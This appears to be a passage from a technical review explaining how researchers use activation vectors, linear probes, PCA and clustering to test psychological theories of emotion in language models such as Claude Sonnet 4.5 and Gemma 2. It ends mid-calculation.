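# Using probes and sparse autoencoder features to test theories of human emotion in language models

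## What theories of emotion predict, and what can be measured inside a model

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can search for patterns that go with a given subject, such as emotion. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) extracted a pattern for each of 171 emotion words, including "happy" and "desperate", from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic.

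Psychologists disagree about how emotions are organised. *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* (Barrett and Lida) reports that after about 150 years of work, researchers agree on little except that emotions deserve study. Language models offer a new kind of evidence. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, and anyone with access to a model's activations can inspect and alter them far more freely than activity in a brain. If the patterns in a model match one theory's account of emotion, that might support the theory, depending on what the theory is meant to explain and what the measurement detects.

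### Concepts, states and reports

The sentence *The dog slipped out through the open gate at noon, and by dark nobody had found it* contains no emotion word, yet most readers know at once how the owner is likely to feel. An emotion concept is the knowledge they use to do this, which covers what worry and sadness are, what causes them and what they lead to. The owner, searching with a tight chest, is in an emotional state. When she tells a friend that she is frantic, or circles 6 out of 7 beside "distressed" on a questionnaire, she gives a report. The concept, the state and the report can occur separately, since a reader can understand worry without feeling it and the owner can be worried but say she is fine.

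Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, a review of methods, say that psychologists very commonly confuse the experience of an emotion with the concept of it. In one of their examples, people read brief stories and rate the emotion. The ratings may reflect what readers feel or what they think is the correct answer, and in most studies nobody knows how much of each. Lin and colleagues attribute many disputes about the number of emotions to researchers studying different things under the same name.

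### Five theories

Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions is about states. *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) treats anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise as separate responses that evolved to deal with recurring tasks in life. It lists nine characteristics of a basic emotion, including a distinctive universal signal, distinctive physiology, presence in other primates, quick onset and brief duration. *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011) lists at least 12. In Ekman's theory, each basic emotion is a family with a common theme and many variations. For example, Ekman and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with lowered and drawn-together brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. Ekman does not think the boundaries between families are fuzzy.

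Ekman was wary of evidence from vocabulary. Phillip Shaver and colleagues had asked people to sort emotion words and found five groups (love, joy, anger, sadness and fear), which overlap only partly with Ekman's list. Ekman replied in a footnote that abstract ratings of words, by people who are not feeling an emotion at the time, need not match spontaneous emotional behaviour. The philosophers Scarantino and Griffiths (2011) generalise this point in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*. Children may learn a word such as "anger" early and adults may use it first, but this is a fact about how people categorise emotions and doesn't establish whether anger itself has an evolutionary origin and its own biological markers.

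*A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) uses judgments about words to place emotion words on a circle with two axes, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Pleasure lies at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, displeasure at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and relaxation at 315. The circumplex is a stronger claim than that two axes matter, because it also requires opposites to sit half a circle apart and words to spread around the circle instead of clustering near the axes. Russell also found that people vary in which category they put a word into, with neighbouring categories the most likely alternatives, and concluded that emotion words have no sharp boundaries.

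The circumplex is first of all a theory of concepts. Russell extended it to self-reports by asking 343 students to rate how well each of a long list of adjectives described their feelings that day. Two components accounted for 45.8% of the variance in the 28 words he analysed. He also argued that people have to interpret their own condition before they experience it as an emotion, and that they do so with the same mental map they use for words. If so, the circumplex describes felt experience as well. In *The Structure of Current Affect*, Barrett and Russell (1999) say without qualification that affect requires two dimensions.

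Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner study the emotions people report after watching short film clips. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* puts their data at 853 people and 2,185 clips. Some viewers gave yes-or-no judgments on 34 emotion categories, and others rated the clips on 14 general scales such as valence and arousal. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) conclude that describing the reports takes at least 27 dimensions, and that gradients connect categories others had thought discrete, such as fear and disgust. They also found that the categories largely account for the general scales, but not the reverse.

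The number 27 is in dispute. Two members of Lin and colleagues' team had used the same clips with 28 continuous rating scales and found three dimensions. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the rule for deciding how many dimensions to keep. One rule keeps a dimension if it explains a good share of the variance, while another keeps any dimension that is statistically reliable, however little variance it explains. They interpret the 27 dimensions as showing which emotions people have distinct concepts for. Lisa Feldman Barrett and others had objected that Cowen and Keltner's method favours the categories the researchers began with. Cowen and Keltner reply that the method is unsupervised, and that conventional factor analysis cannot detect a category, such as awe, that people report differently from every other category.

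Appraisal theorists such as Klaus Scherer, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth try to explain what triggers an emotion. An appraisal is a judgment about whether a situation is new or pleasant, whether it helps or hinders one's goals, who caused it, or whether one can do anything about it. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* states the core claim that the combination of these judgments determines the type and intensity of the emotion. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* gives the example of a traffic jam, which angers a driver who must arrive on time but hardly affects one who is in no hurry. Similarly, an owner whose dog gets lost is likely to be angry if a careless visitor left the gate open, but will feel guilty if she left it open herself. *Understanding the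 Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits and the Cognitive* processes behind emotion describes appraisal as the start of an emotional episode, accompanied by changes in feeling, motivation, body and expression.

Constructionists think people create emotions by using what they know about emotion to interpret bodily sensations, rather than having a fixed response to a trigger. For example, a person in a dark alley turns her pounding heart and sweaty palms into fear by applying what she knows about fear. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, compare an emotion to table salt, which has properties that neither sodium nor chlorine has. They argue that language matters because instances of an emotion have so little in common. One angry person may scowl while another does not, and the word "anger" is the "glue" that holds such cases together.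 Their evidence includes experiments in which people with impaired access to the meanings of emotion words saw scowling and frowning faces as merely unpleasant.

Barrett and Lida allow for even more variation. In their theory of constructed emotion, the brain assembles a category afresh each time to suit the situation and the body's needs, so an angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh. Unlike appraisal theorists, they hold that appraisals describe how someone experiences a situation and do not cause the emotion. Their theory is about emotional states, but it treats the concept of an emotion as part of the state, so evidence about concepts matters more for their theory than for Ekman's.

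### The human data

Researchers who compare models with people mainly use two kinds of data. One is affect norms, which are people's average ratings of words for valence, arousal and sometimes dominance. Each of Russell's 28 words had such ratings from at least 27 people. The valence and arousal scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), as they should be if the two axes are independent.

Similarity judgments record how similar people think two emotions are. For *Feelings or Words?* (2004), Barrett had students rate every pairing of 16 adjectives in both orders, making 240 judgments on a seven-point scale. Russell used a quicker method, in which 34 students sorted words on cards into 4, 7, 10 and then 13 groups. The more often students grouped two words together, the more similar the words were counted as being. Multidimensional scaling turns such data into a map with similar words close together.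 Researchers use the misfit between map and data, known as stress, to judge how many dimensions the map needs. In Russell's data, stress fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, and then only to 0.053 with three.

Norms and similarity judgments come from people thinking about words, so they are evidence about concepts. Barrett's study tested whether reports of feeling contain anything more. Her participants compared words and also rated their own feelings, three times a day for 60 days in the first study. If the reports reflected only how people understand words, someone who gave arousal a large weight when judging words should also have stressed it when describing feelings. This link was small and inconsistent for valence but stronger for arousal, with correlations of about 0.36 in the second study. On average, people leaned towards arousal when they compared words and towards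 valence when they reported feelings. Barrett concluded that reports reflect more than how a person understands words, though she conceded that no independent measure of feeling exists to check them against.

The leaning towards arousal may depend on the task. *Temporal Unfolding of Micro-valences in Facial Expression* reports that Fontaine, Scherer and Soriano studied emotion terms in 23 languages and found four dimensions, of which valence was by far the most powerful. In any case, if a model's patterns match affect norms, they match something people know about words, and it would be a separate result if they also matched what people report when they feel something.

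### Layers, activations and directions

The lost-dog sentence enters a model as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its static embedding, which is the same in every sentence. Each of the model's layers then revises every list using the tokens before it. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation, and in a large model it has thousands of numbers. Because each position draws only on earlier text, the activation at "dog" cannot reflect the escape, while the activation at the final full stop can reflect the gate, the hours gone by and the failed search. Researchers therefore have to choose which layer and position to measure. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

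One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of axes, and a direction as an arrow in that space. An emotion vector is the arrow for one emotion. To find theirs, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion word, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and then subtracted the average over all the emotions:

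v(sad) = mean activation on sad stories − mean activation over all emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short and about a person. Another step removes the directions along which activations vary most in unemotional text, because these had sometimes interfered with the results.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

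Here u · v is the dot product (the matching entries multiplied together and then summed), and |u| is the length of u. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A researcher can compare the activation at the end of the lost-dog sentence with the vector for sadness to estimate how strongly the activation represents sadness. She can also compare the emotion vectors with one another. A table of cosine similarities between all pairs of emotions is a model's closest equivalent to human similarity judgments, and representational similarity analysis correlates such tables.

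A linear probe gets at the information by training instead of averaging. The researcher collects activations from many texts with known labels. Calling one such activation h, she fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p(sad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

comes out close to 1 for sad texts and close to 0 for the rest. To predict a rating such as valence, she fits w · h + b directly. Suppose a toy model has only two numbers in each activation, and that at the end of the lost-dog sentence h is (2, −1). With weights (1.5, 0.5) and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives "sad" a probability of about 0.82. (Sofroniew and colleagues also use "probe" for an emotion vector when they measure how far an activation extends along it.)

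A probe has thousands of weights, enough to fit coincidental patterns in its training texts. Researchers test it on texts held back from training, but this test can fail to reveal the problem when those texts share the same patterns. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one probe to detect a speaker's emotion whether or not the speaker showed it. The probe performed well above chance on held-back dialogues, but when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion.

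### What can be read out and what the model uses

A successful probe shows that someone can read information about sadness out of the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe might also recover from the activations at the same full stop that the sentence mentions an animal and has two clauses, and the model may not use either fact to predict the next word.

To find out about use, researchers intervene. In steering they add a multiple of a direction to the activation,

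h′ = h + a × v

where a sets the strength, and let the model continue. If the vector for "calm" yields a continuation in which the owner finishes her dinner, and the vector for "desperate" has her knocking on doors at midnight, then the direction affects what the model writes. In ablation they set chosen units to zero and look for what the model can no longer do, such as naming the owner's likely feeling. The units may belong to the model itself or to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary.

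Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether a "blissful" vector tracks the model's stated preferences among 64 activities and whether it also influences them. Activities with a high reading on the vector tended to rank high (a correlation of 0.71), so the vector carries information about the model's preferences. Steering with the vector while the model processed half of the activities raised the preference scores of those activities by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which is evidence that the vector influences preferences.

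Interventions also have weaknesses. Strong steering can push activations to values that ordinary text never produces, so it is better evidence of what a direction can do than of what it normally does. An ablation may have no effect because the same information survives elsewhere in the model. Neither technique can show by itself that a model has an emotional state rather than only a concept of the emotion. A model can continue a story about a lost dog by using knowledge of how sad people behave, just as a novelist can use that knowledge without being sad.

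### What would count for and against each theory

| Theory | A finding its holders could call support | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotions | Emotion vectors fall into a few tight groups that match Ekman's families, with gaps between them | None that is easy to name; a smooth spread without groups comes closest |
| Circumplex | The two strongest axes follow human norms for valence and arousal, and the words form a ring in Russell's order | Other axes dominate, or the words gather in clumps |
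| Many categories joined by gradients | Single emotions such as awe have reliable directions that valence, arousal and other general scales cannot reproduce, and mixed situations fall between them | A few general scales capture everything that activations carry about emotion categories |
| Appraisal | Probes can read out appraisals such as blame and control, and changing one of them changes the emotion that the model attributes | Appraisals change and the attributed emotion stays the same |
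| Constructionist | A model trained on text alone acquires human-like emotion categories, and activations for one emotion differ widely between situations | None that is easy to name; instances of fear as uniform as instances of "apple" come closest |

Measurements inside a model are less likely to contradict Ekman's theory than the others. Most of his nine characteristics of basic emotions, such as facial signals and presence in other primates, have no counterpart in a program that processes text. The main exception is the events that bring an emotion on. Ekman could cite tight groups of emotion vectors as support but dismiss a smooth spread, because he had already argued that vocabulary is a poor guide to emotions. A smooth spread would weaken a related claim, that people's emotion concepts fall into the same families as the emotions themselves.

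Finding axes of valence and arousal in a model would fit Russell's theory, but it would not count against the others. Lin and colleagues call these two dimensions perhaps the most widely agreed upon across theories. Cowen and Keltner object only that the two are insufficient, and Barrett and Lida regard both as features that the brain computes while it makes sense of a situation. Russell's distinctive claim is that emotions form a ring in the space of these two dimensions, so a study that reports the axes without testing for the ring has tested only the part of his theory that his rivals accept.

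Russell disagrees with Cowen and Keltner about how to decide when to stop adding dimensions, and the same disagreement applies to models. A researcher who starts with a set of 171 vectors and keeps the components that explain most of the variance will report a handful of dimensions. Another who starts with the same set and keeps every component that recurs in fresh stories could report many more, though both would be describing the same activations.

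Appraisal theory allows the most direct experiment, because a researcher can change a single judgment, such as who left the gate open, and keep everything else the same. But people's concept of anger includes its link to blame, so a model that has learned the concept from text would pass the test even if appraisals did not cause emotions in people. Barrett and Lida, who think appraisals do not cause emotions, would expect the same result.

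Constructionist theory is the hardest to test. Averaging produces a single vector for any category, however varied its members, so finding one for fear is no evidence that instances of fear are alike. A test has to measure the spread around the average. Half of the theory also concerns the body, which a language model lacks. A model that learned human-like emotion categories from text would fit the theory's claim that words bind varied instances into a category, but a constructionist could attribute a failure to the missing body. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) call their theory and basic emotion theory irreconcilable, with assumptions so different that each needs its own methods of evaluation. If they are right, no single measurement inside a model could decide between the two theories.

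## Valence and arousal as the main axes of emotion vectors

Most theories of emotion are compatible with valence and arousal as dimensions. In 2026, at least five research teams looked for these two dimensions inside language models, and all five found valence in some form. Arousal usually matched human ratings less well than valence did, and the match depended on which words, texts and layers the researchers chose.

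### From stories to emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors from 205,200 stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote on topics such as a neighbour's dog that keeps escaping into someone's yard. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Without that rule, the vector for "sad" might have represented little more than the presence of the word "sad".

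Each vector is the mean activation on an emotion's 1,200 stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. The researchers left out the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion may not be clear until then. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of the topic's influence.

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers in each activation and the researcher studies only three emotions:

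| Emotion | Mean activation | Emotion vector (after subtracting the grand mean, (4, 5)) |
|---|---|---|
| Joyful | (7, 6) | (3, 1) |
| Terrified | (1, 6) | (−3, 1) |
| Sleepy | (4, 3) | (0, −2) |

The activations for "joyful" and "terrified" have a cosine similarity of 0.77 before the subtraction and −0.80 after it. An emotion vector therefore describes how an emotion differs from the others on the list, and a different list would give different vectors.

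### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, called the first principal component. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first with the most spread, and so on. Spread here is the sum of squared positions along a direction. In the toy model, the spread of the three vectors is 3² + (−3)² + 0² = 18 along the first number and 1² + 1² + (−2)² = 6 along the second. No slanted direction gives more than 18, so the first component lies along the first number and accounts for 18/24, or 75%, of the variance. The second accounts for the other 25%.

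Each emotion has a score on each component. On the first component, "joyful" scores 3, "sleepy" 0 and "terrified" −3, so this component looks like valence. On the second, "joyful" and "terrified" both score 1 and "sleepy" scores −2, so this one looks like arousal. PCA uses no information about valence or arousal, so a researcher has to justify these names by comparing the scores with human ratings. The sign of a component is arbitrary, and researchers flip it if pleasant emotions get negative scores.

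PCA's axes become unreliable when two components have nearly equal spread. If "joyful" and "terrified" were at (1.73, 1) and (−1.73, 1), the spread would be about 6 in every direction, and a tiny change in the data could turn the axes to any angle. The distances between the three emotions would barely change, but the second component might no longer line up with arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues used PCA twice. Before looking for the main axes, they used it to clean the vectors. They had Claude write emotionally neutral dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help, such as with a programming task, and found the components that together explain half of the variance in activations on these dialogues. They then removed each such component p (scaled to length 1) from every emotion vector v:

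v′ = v − (v · p) p

This step can also remove emotional information. If the second number in the toy model varied most in neutral text, p would be (0, 1), and cleaning would turn the vector for "sleepy" into (0, 0). The risk seems to have been small in Claude, since Sofroniew and colleagues got qualitatively the same findings with uncleaned vectors.

### The match in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Sofroniew and colleagues applied PCA to the 171 cleaned vectors, the first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene and reflective emotions from angry and playful ones.

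Comparing the first two components with human ratings tests whether they are valence and arousal. In a study that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, 300 people rated 151 emotion terms, 45 of which also have emotion vectors. Across those 45, scores on the first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81, and scores on the second correlated with arousal ratings at 0.66.

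Forty-five words allow only rough estimates. The usual way to get a 95% interval for a correlation r is to transform it with Fisher's formula,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and transform the results back. With n = 45 the margin is 0.302. For valence, z is 1.127, so the limits are 0.825 and 1.429, which correspond to correlations of 0.68 and 0.89. For arousal, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.80. The intervals overlap, so the Claude result alone is weak evidence that arousal matches less well than valence. Even these intervals are somewhat optimistic, because the formula treats the words as a random sample, whereas the 45 are simply those that two research teams happened to choose.

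Valence and arousal are the largest dimensions in Claude's emotion vectors, but together they account for only about 41% of the variance. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the match as a sanity check and were not surprised by it, since they expected that even a simple model of word meanings might show similar structure.

### The same procedure on Gemma 2

Five months later, Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 46 layers. Hollowell used the base version, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 from the same prompt. Using Claude for both sets of stories makes the two models easier to compare, but both results depend on how Claude portrays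 emotions in fiction.

At layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through Gemma, the first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85). The second explained 13.4% and correlated with arousal ratings at 0.67 (0.48 to 0.80). The first component was almost unrelated to arousal, and the second to valence. Hollowell shuffled the ratings among the words 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as either real one. Claude's correlations of 0.81 and 0.66 fall inside Gemma's intervals, so the differences between the models could be due to chance.

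By the original measure, then, arousal replicated almost exactly. Hollowell nevertheless declined to count it as replicated, because he also required each axis to hold up across different sizes of emotion list and different ranges of layers. Valence met this requirement and arousal did not:

- **Emotion list.** When Hollowell ran PCA on the 45 rated emotions alone instead of all 171, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, it left the second component about two times in three, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.
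- **Layers.** The second component's correlation with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it became reliably positive only from layer 27. The correlation for valence was positive throughout, at roughly 0.5 in the early layers and 0.74 in the later ones.

The near-tie in the toy example helps explain this. In Gemma, the third component accounts for 11.6% of the variance, almost as much as the second, so small changes can shift arousal from one to the other. When Hollowell predicted arousal ratings from both components together, the correlation at layer 26 was 0.71, compared with 0.41 for the second component alone. Layer 26 therefore contained information about arousal, even though its arousal axis seemed to have the wrong sign. Sofroniew and colleagues had also noticed that arousal is spread across the second and third components in a way that depends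 on the layer. Hollowell's verdict is about whether arousal has a stable axis of its own, and on that point the results for Gemma and Claude seem to agree.

### Six sizes and versions of one model

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, October 2026) applied the procedure to three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow users' requests. The sizes are measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

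| Gemma 2 model | Variance on first component | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 31.6% | 0.711 | 0.499 |
| 2B tuned | 31.9% | 0.764 | 0.363 |
| 9B base | 29.8% | 0.715 | 0.577 |
| 9B tuned | 29.2% | 0.777 | 0.554 |
| 27B base | 26.7% | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| 27B tuned | 27.3% | 0.772 | 0.578 |

Across the six models, the correlation with valence hardly varies, while the correlation with arousal ranges from 0.36 to 0.67 and is always lower than the correlation with valence.

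Instruction tuning has little effect on either axis. It raised the valence correlation by 0.056 on average and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083, though Hollowell had predicted that both would rise. Both changes are below 0.15, the minimum he had set in advance for a difference to count. That threshold was stricter than necessary because it ignored that both sides of each comparison use the same 45 words. A later check that accounted for this suggested that the shifts are real but small. The base models also show both axes, so the axes do not depend on training a model to be a helpful, pleasant assistant.

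The arousal correlation also rises with size at the layers Hollowell measured, from 0.50 in the smallest base model to 0.67 in the largest, but almost all of this difference comes from the choice of layer in the 2B model. Two-thirds of its 26 layers is 17.33, which Hollowell rounded down to 17. Rounding up to layer 18 would have given an arousal correlation of 0.656.

Hollowell ran PCA again on the 45 rated emotions alone. Arousal moved to the third component in all six models but matched the ratings as well as before, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.77. With a longer list of 161 emotions from the NRC-VAD lexicon, a large collection of human word ratings, arousal returned to the second component in five of the six models. With 126 emotions from another collection, by Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues, it did so in only two.

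In these six models, the first two components account for 40% to 45% of the variance. Hollowell also calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions effectively share the variance. The ratio was between 6.9 and 8.4, whereas it would be 2 if two components shared all the variance equally. This fits poorly with the view that emotion concepts need only two dimensions, though it is also far below the 27 dimensions that Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner found in people's reports. Hollowell did not test what the third component represents. One candidate is dominance, the feeling of being in control, which Russell and Mehrabian's participants also rated.

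### Stories by other writers

Claude wrote the stories used for all these results. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) instead had two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They then extracted vectors from both models using both sets of stories, and compared the components with ratings from the NRC-VAD lexicon.

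At its best layer, the first component's correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of writer and reader. The correlation with arousal depended more on which model wrote the stories than on which model read them. The best correlations were 0.17 in Apertus and 0.21 in Gemma with stories by Apertus, and 0.45 and 0.41 with stories by Gemma. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of arousal, but they did not test this. Nine stories per emotion also give much noisier averages than 1,200, and picking the best of 30 or 40 layers makes any correlation look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

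Valence was less stable across layers in Apertus and Gemma-4-E4B than in Gemma 2. In Apertus, the valence correlation was near zero through the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaked early, and with Apertus's stories it was near zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotion vectors changed little at that point, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the valence information remained but no longer lay along the first component. Hollowell's finding that valence is stable across layers may therefore not extend to other model families.

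### Tests on Reddit comments and single words

Two other teams used GoEmotions instead of model-written stories. GoEmotions is a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its comments and subtracted the average for neutral comments. In Llama, the first component of these vectors correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal at more than 0.54. Hollowell attributes the difference from his own result to the shorter list of emotions, because the arousal axis also tended to disappear in Gemma 2 when he used only 27 emotions.

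Sun and colleagues then built axes from combinations of components instead of single ones. They asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion labels, and fitted two axes to those ratings with ridge regression, which finds a weighted combination of components while discouraging extreme weights. In Llama, the fitted axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. A good fit is easy to achieve with 27 points and several adjustable weights, so a test on new words is more informative. The researchers fed the model 44,728 words with human ratings in the NRC-VAD lexicon and measured their positions on the two axes. At the best layers, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. With so many words, even the arousal correlation cannot be explained by chance, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variance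 in the ratings.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mapped emotions by how easily probes could separate them. They had Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B classify the Reddit comments, then trained a linear probe to separate each pair of emotions, using activations from comments that the model had classified correctly. They treated two emotions as close together if the probe separated them poorly. They used multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into a two-dimensional map for each layer, then rotated and resized the map to fit the ANEW norms, a set of human valence and arousal ratings from 1999.

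Across 17 emotions, the map fitted the norms better than shuffled labels would in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 (including the last 14), and 34 of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's 80. Chance would produce about one such layer in 20. These counts are good evidence that the maps resemble human ratings, but they do not show that both dimensions contribute. The test scores valence and arousal together, so a map that matched the norms well on valence but poorly on arousal could still pass. The two smaller models classified fewer than a fifth of the comments correctly, so their maps describe only the minority of cases that they handled well.

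### Whether the emotions form a ring

Russell's circumplex requires emotions to form a ring, and none of the correlations above tests for one. Hollowell plotted the 171 emotions on Gemma's two main components and found familiar words in the expected quadrants, with "outraged" among the unpleasant, activated emotions and "loving" among the pleasant, calmer ones. This doesn't establish a ring, because the words could fall in the same quadrants even if the points also filled the middle.

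To measure how closely the 27 emotions form a ring, Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to them and divided their average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring would score infinitely high, and points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83. Llama scored 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76, so only Llama's emotions are clearly more ring-like than a disc. The researchers had also chosen the axes to reproduce the models' own ratings of the emotion words, so if those ratings form a rough ring, the vectors are likely to form one too.

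Choi and Weber's maps instead look like a V, with neutral comments at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. In a V, arousal rises with the strength of valence, whereas a ring would also include emotions with very high or very low arousal that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The labels may partly explain the V. GoEmotions includes excitement, anger and fear but has no category for calm or sleepiness, so the low-arousal side of a ring would be nearly empty. Hollowell used 171 emotions, including both of these, and found only a weak V, with a correlation of 0.24 between the strength of valence and the arousal component. These studies therefore support Russell's two axes much more strongly than his ring.

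### Why arousal is weaker

Part of the explanation is that PCA favours valence. Fontaine, Scherer and Soriano found across 23 languages that people's emotion words differ more in valence than in anything else. PCA assigns the first component to the largest source of variance, so valence comes first almost regardless of which words are on the list. Arousal competes with other differences of similar size, so its position among the components depends on the list, the layer and the stories. This accounts for much of the instability, which reflects the method as much as the models. Hollowell fitted a combination of several components to the arousal ratings, as Sun and colleagues had done, and the correlation in Gemma 2 27B rose to 0.89, though a fitted combination always matches better than a single component.

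Another likely reason is that arousal depends more on context. "Funeral" is unpleasant in almost any sentence, but "waiting" may be calm at a bus stop and tense outside an operating theatre. Sun and colleagues explain their low correlation with isolated words this way. The results of van der Ben and colleagues also fit this explanation, since the same model showed more or less arousal depending on who had written the stories they used. In Gemma 2, much of the valence axis is already present in the static embeddings, while the arousal axis appears only after the layers have processed the text. Hollowell suggests that valence may be a property of words and arousal a property of situations, but says that his tests cannot settle the question.

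Missing context cannot fully explain the results for isolated words, because the people who produced the NRC-VAD ratings also judged words without a surrounding story. They evidently agreed enough to give ratings that a model can partly predict. Sun and colleagues' axes may have transferred badly to these words. The axes came from 27 emotion categories in Reddit comments, and most of the 44,728 words do not name an emotion.

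The correlation for arousal could also be lower because people rate arousal less consistently than valence. For an axis measured without error, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is 1 for perfectly consistent ratings and 0 for pure noise. If Claude's two axes match human judgments equally well and the valence ratings are perfectly reliable, an arousal reliability of (0.66/0.81)², or about 0.66, would explain the whole gap between 0.81 and 0.66. That is a modest amount of noise. On the same assumptions, explaining the gap between 0.71 and 0.23 for single words would require a reliability of about 0.10. Ratings that noisy could not correlate with anything at much more than 0.32, yet the arousal component in Gemma 2 27B correlated at 0.64 with ratings of 161 emotion words from the same lexicon. Noise in the ratings could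 therefore explain small gaps, but probably not the large one.

None of this shows that people rate arousal less reliably than valence. Hollowell's arousal correlation for Gemma 2 27B was 0.67 with Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, 0.64 with NRC-VAD and 0.50 with Warriner's, but the three collections cover different emotions, so the differences do not measure reliability. To find out, researchers would have to split each collection's raters into two groups and check how closely the groups' average ratings agree, separately for valence and arousal.

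## Emotion categories and families in model activations

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so a map with only valence and arousal places them close together. In *Emotion norms for 6000 Polish word meanings*, words for anger and sadness also occupy the same area of the map, so their valence and arousal ratings alone do not show which emotion a word belongs to.

In Claude and Gemma 2, the first two components account for less than half of the variance among emotion vectors. The rest might reflect a few tight families, as Ekman's theory would suggest, many fine categories like those Cowen and Keltner found in people's reports, or further broad dimensions. To find out, researchers sort emotions, or texts that express them, into groups and check how similar the members of each group are.

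### How clustering works

K-means clustering sorts points into k groups, and the researcher chooses k. The algorithm starts with k centres at random positions and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It returns k groups even if the points form a single uniform cloud, and different random starts, known as seeds, can lead to different groups.

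For example, eight emotions might lie on a line, with grieving at 0, sad at 1, nervous at 4, afraid at 5, content at 20, calm at 21, excited at 24 and joyful at 25. With k = 2, the best grouping separates the unpleasant emotions from the pleasant ones. With k = 4, the best grouping is four neighbouring pairs.

The silhouette measures how well a grouping separates the points. For each point, a is the average distance to the rest of its own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group:

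s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a value near 0 means it lies on the border between groups. With two groups, "sad" has a = 2.67 and b = 21.5, so its silhouette is 0.88. The average over all eight emotions is 0.85 with two groups and 0.75 with four, so two groups fit better by this measure, even though the four pairs do not overlap.

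The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It counts the pairs of emotions that both groupings keep together and corrects for chance. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0. Suppose one run gives the four pairs above and another moves "nervous" in with "grieving" and "sad". The first run keeps 4 pairs together, the second keeps 5, and they have 3 in common. With 28 possible pairs, chance would give 4 × 5/28 = 0.71 in common, so the index is

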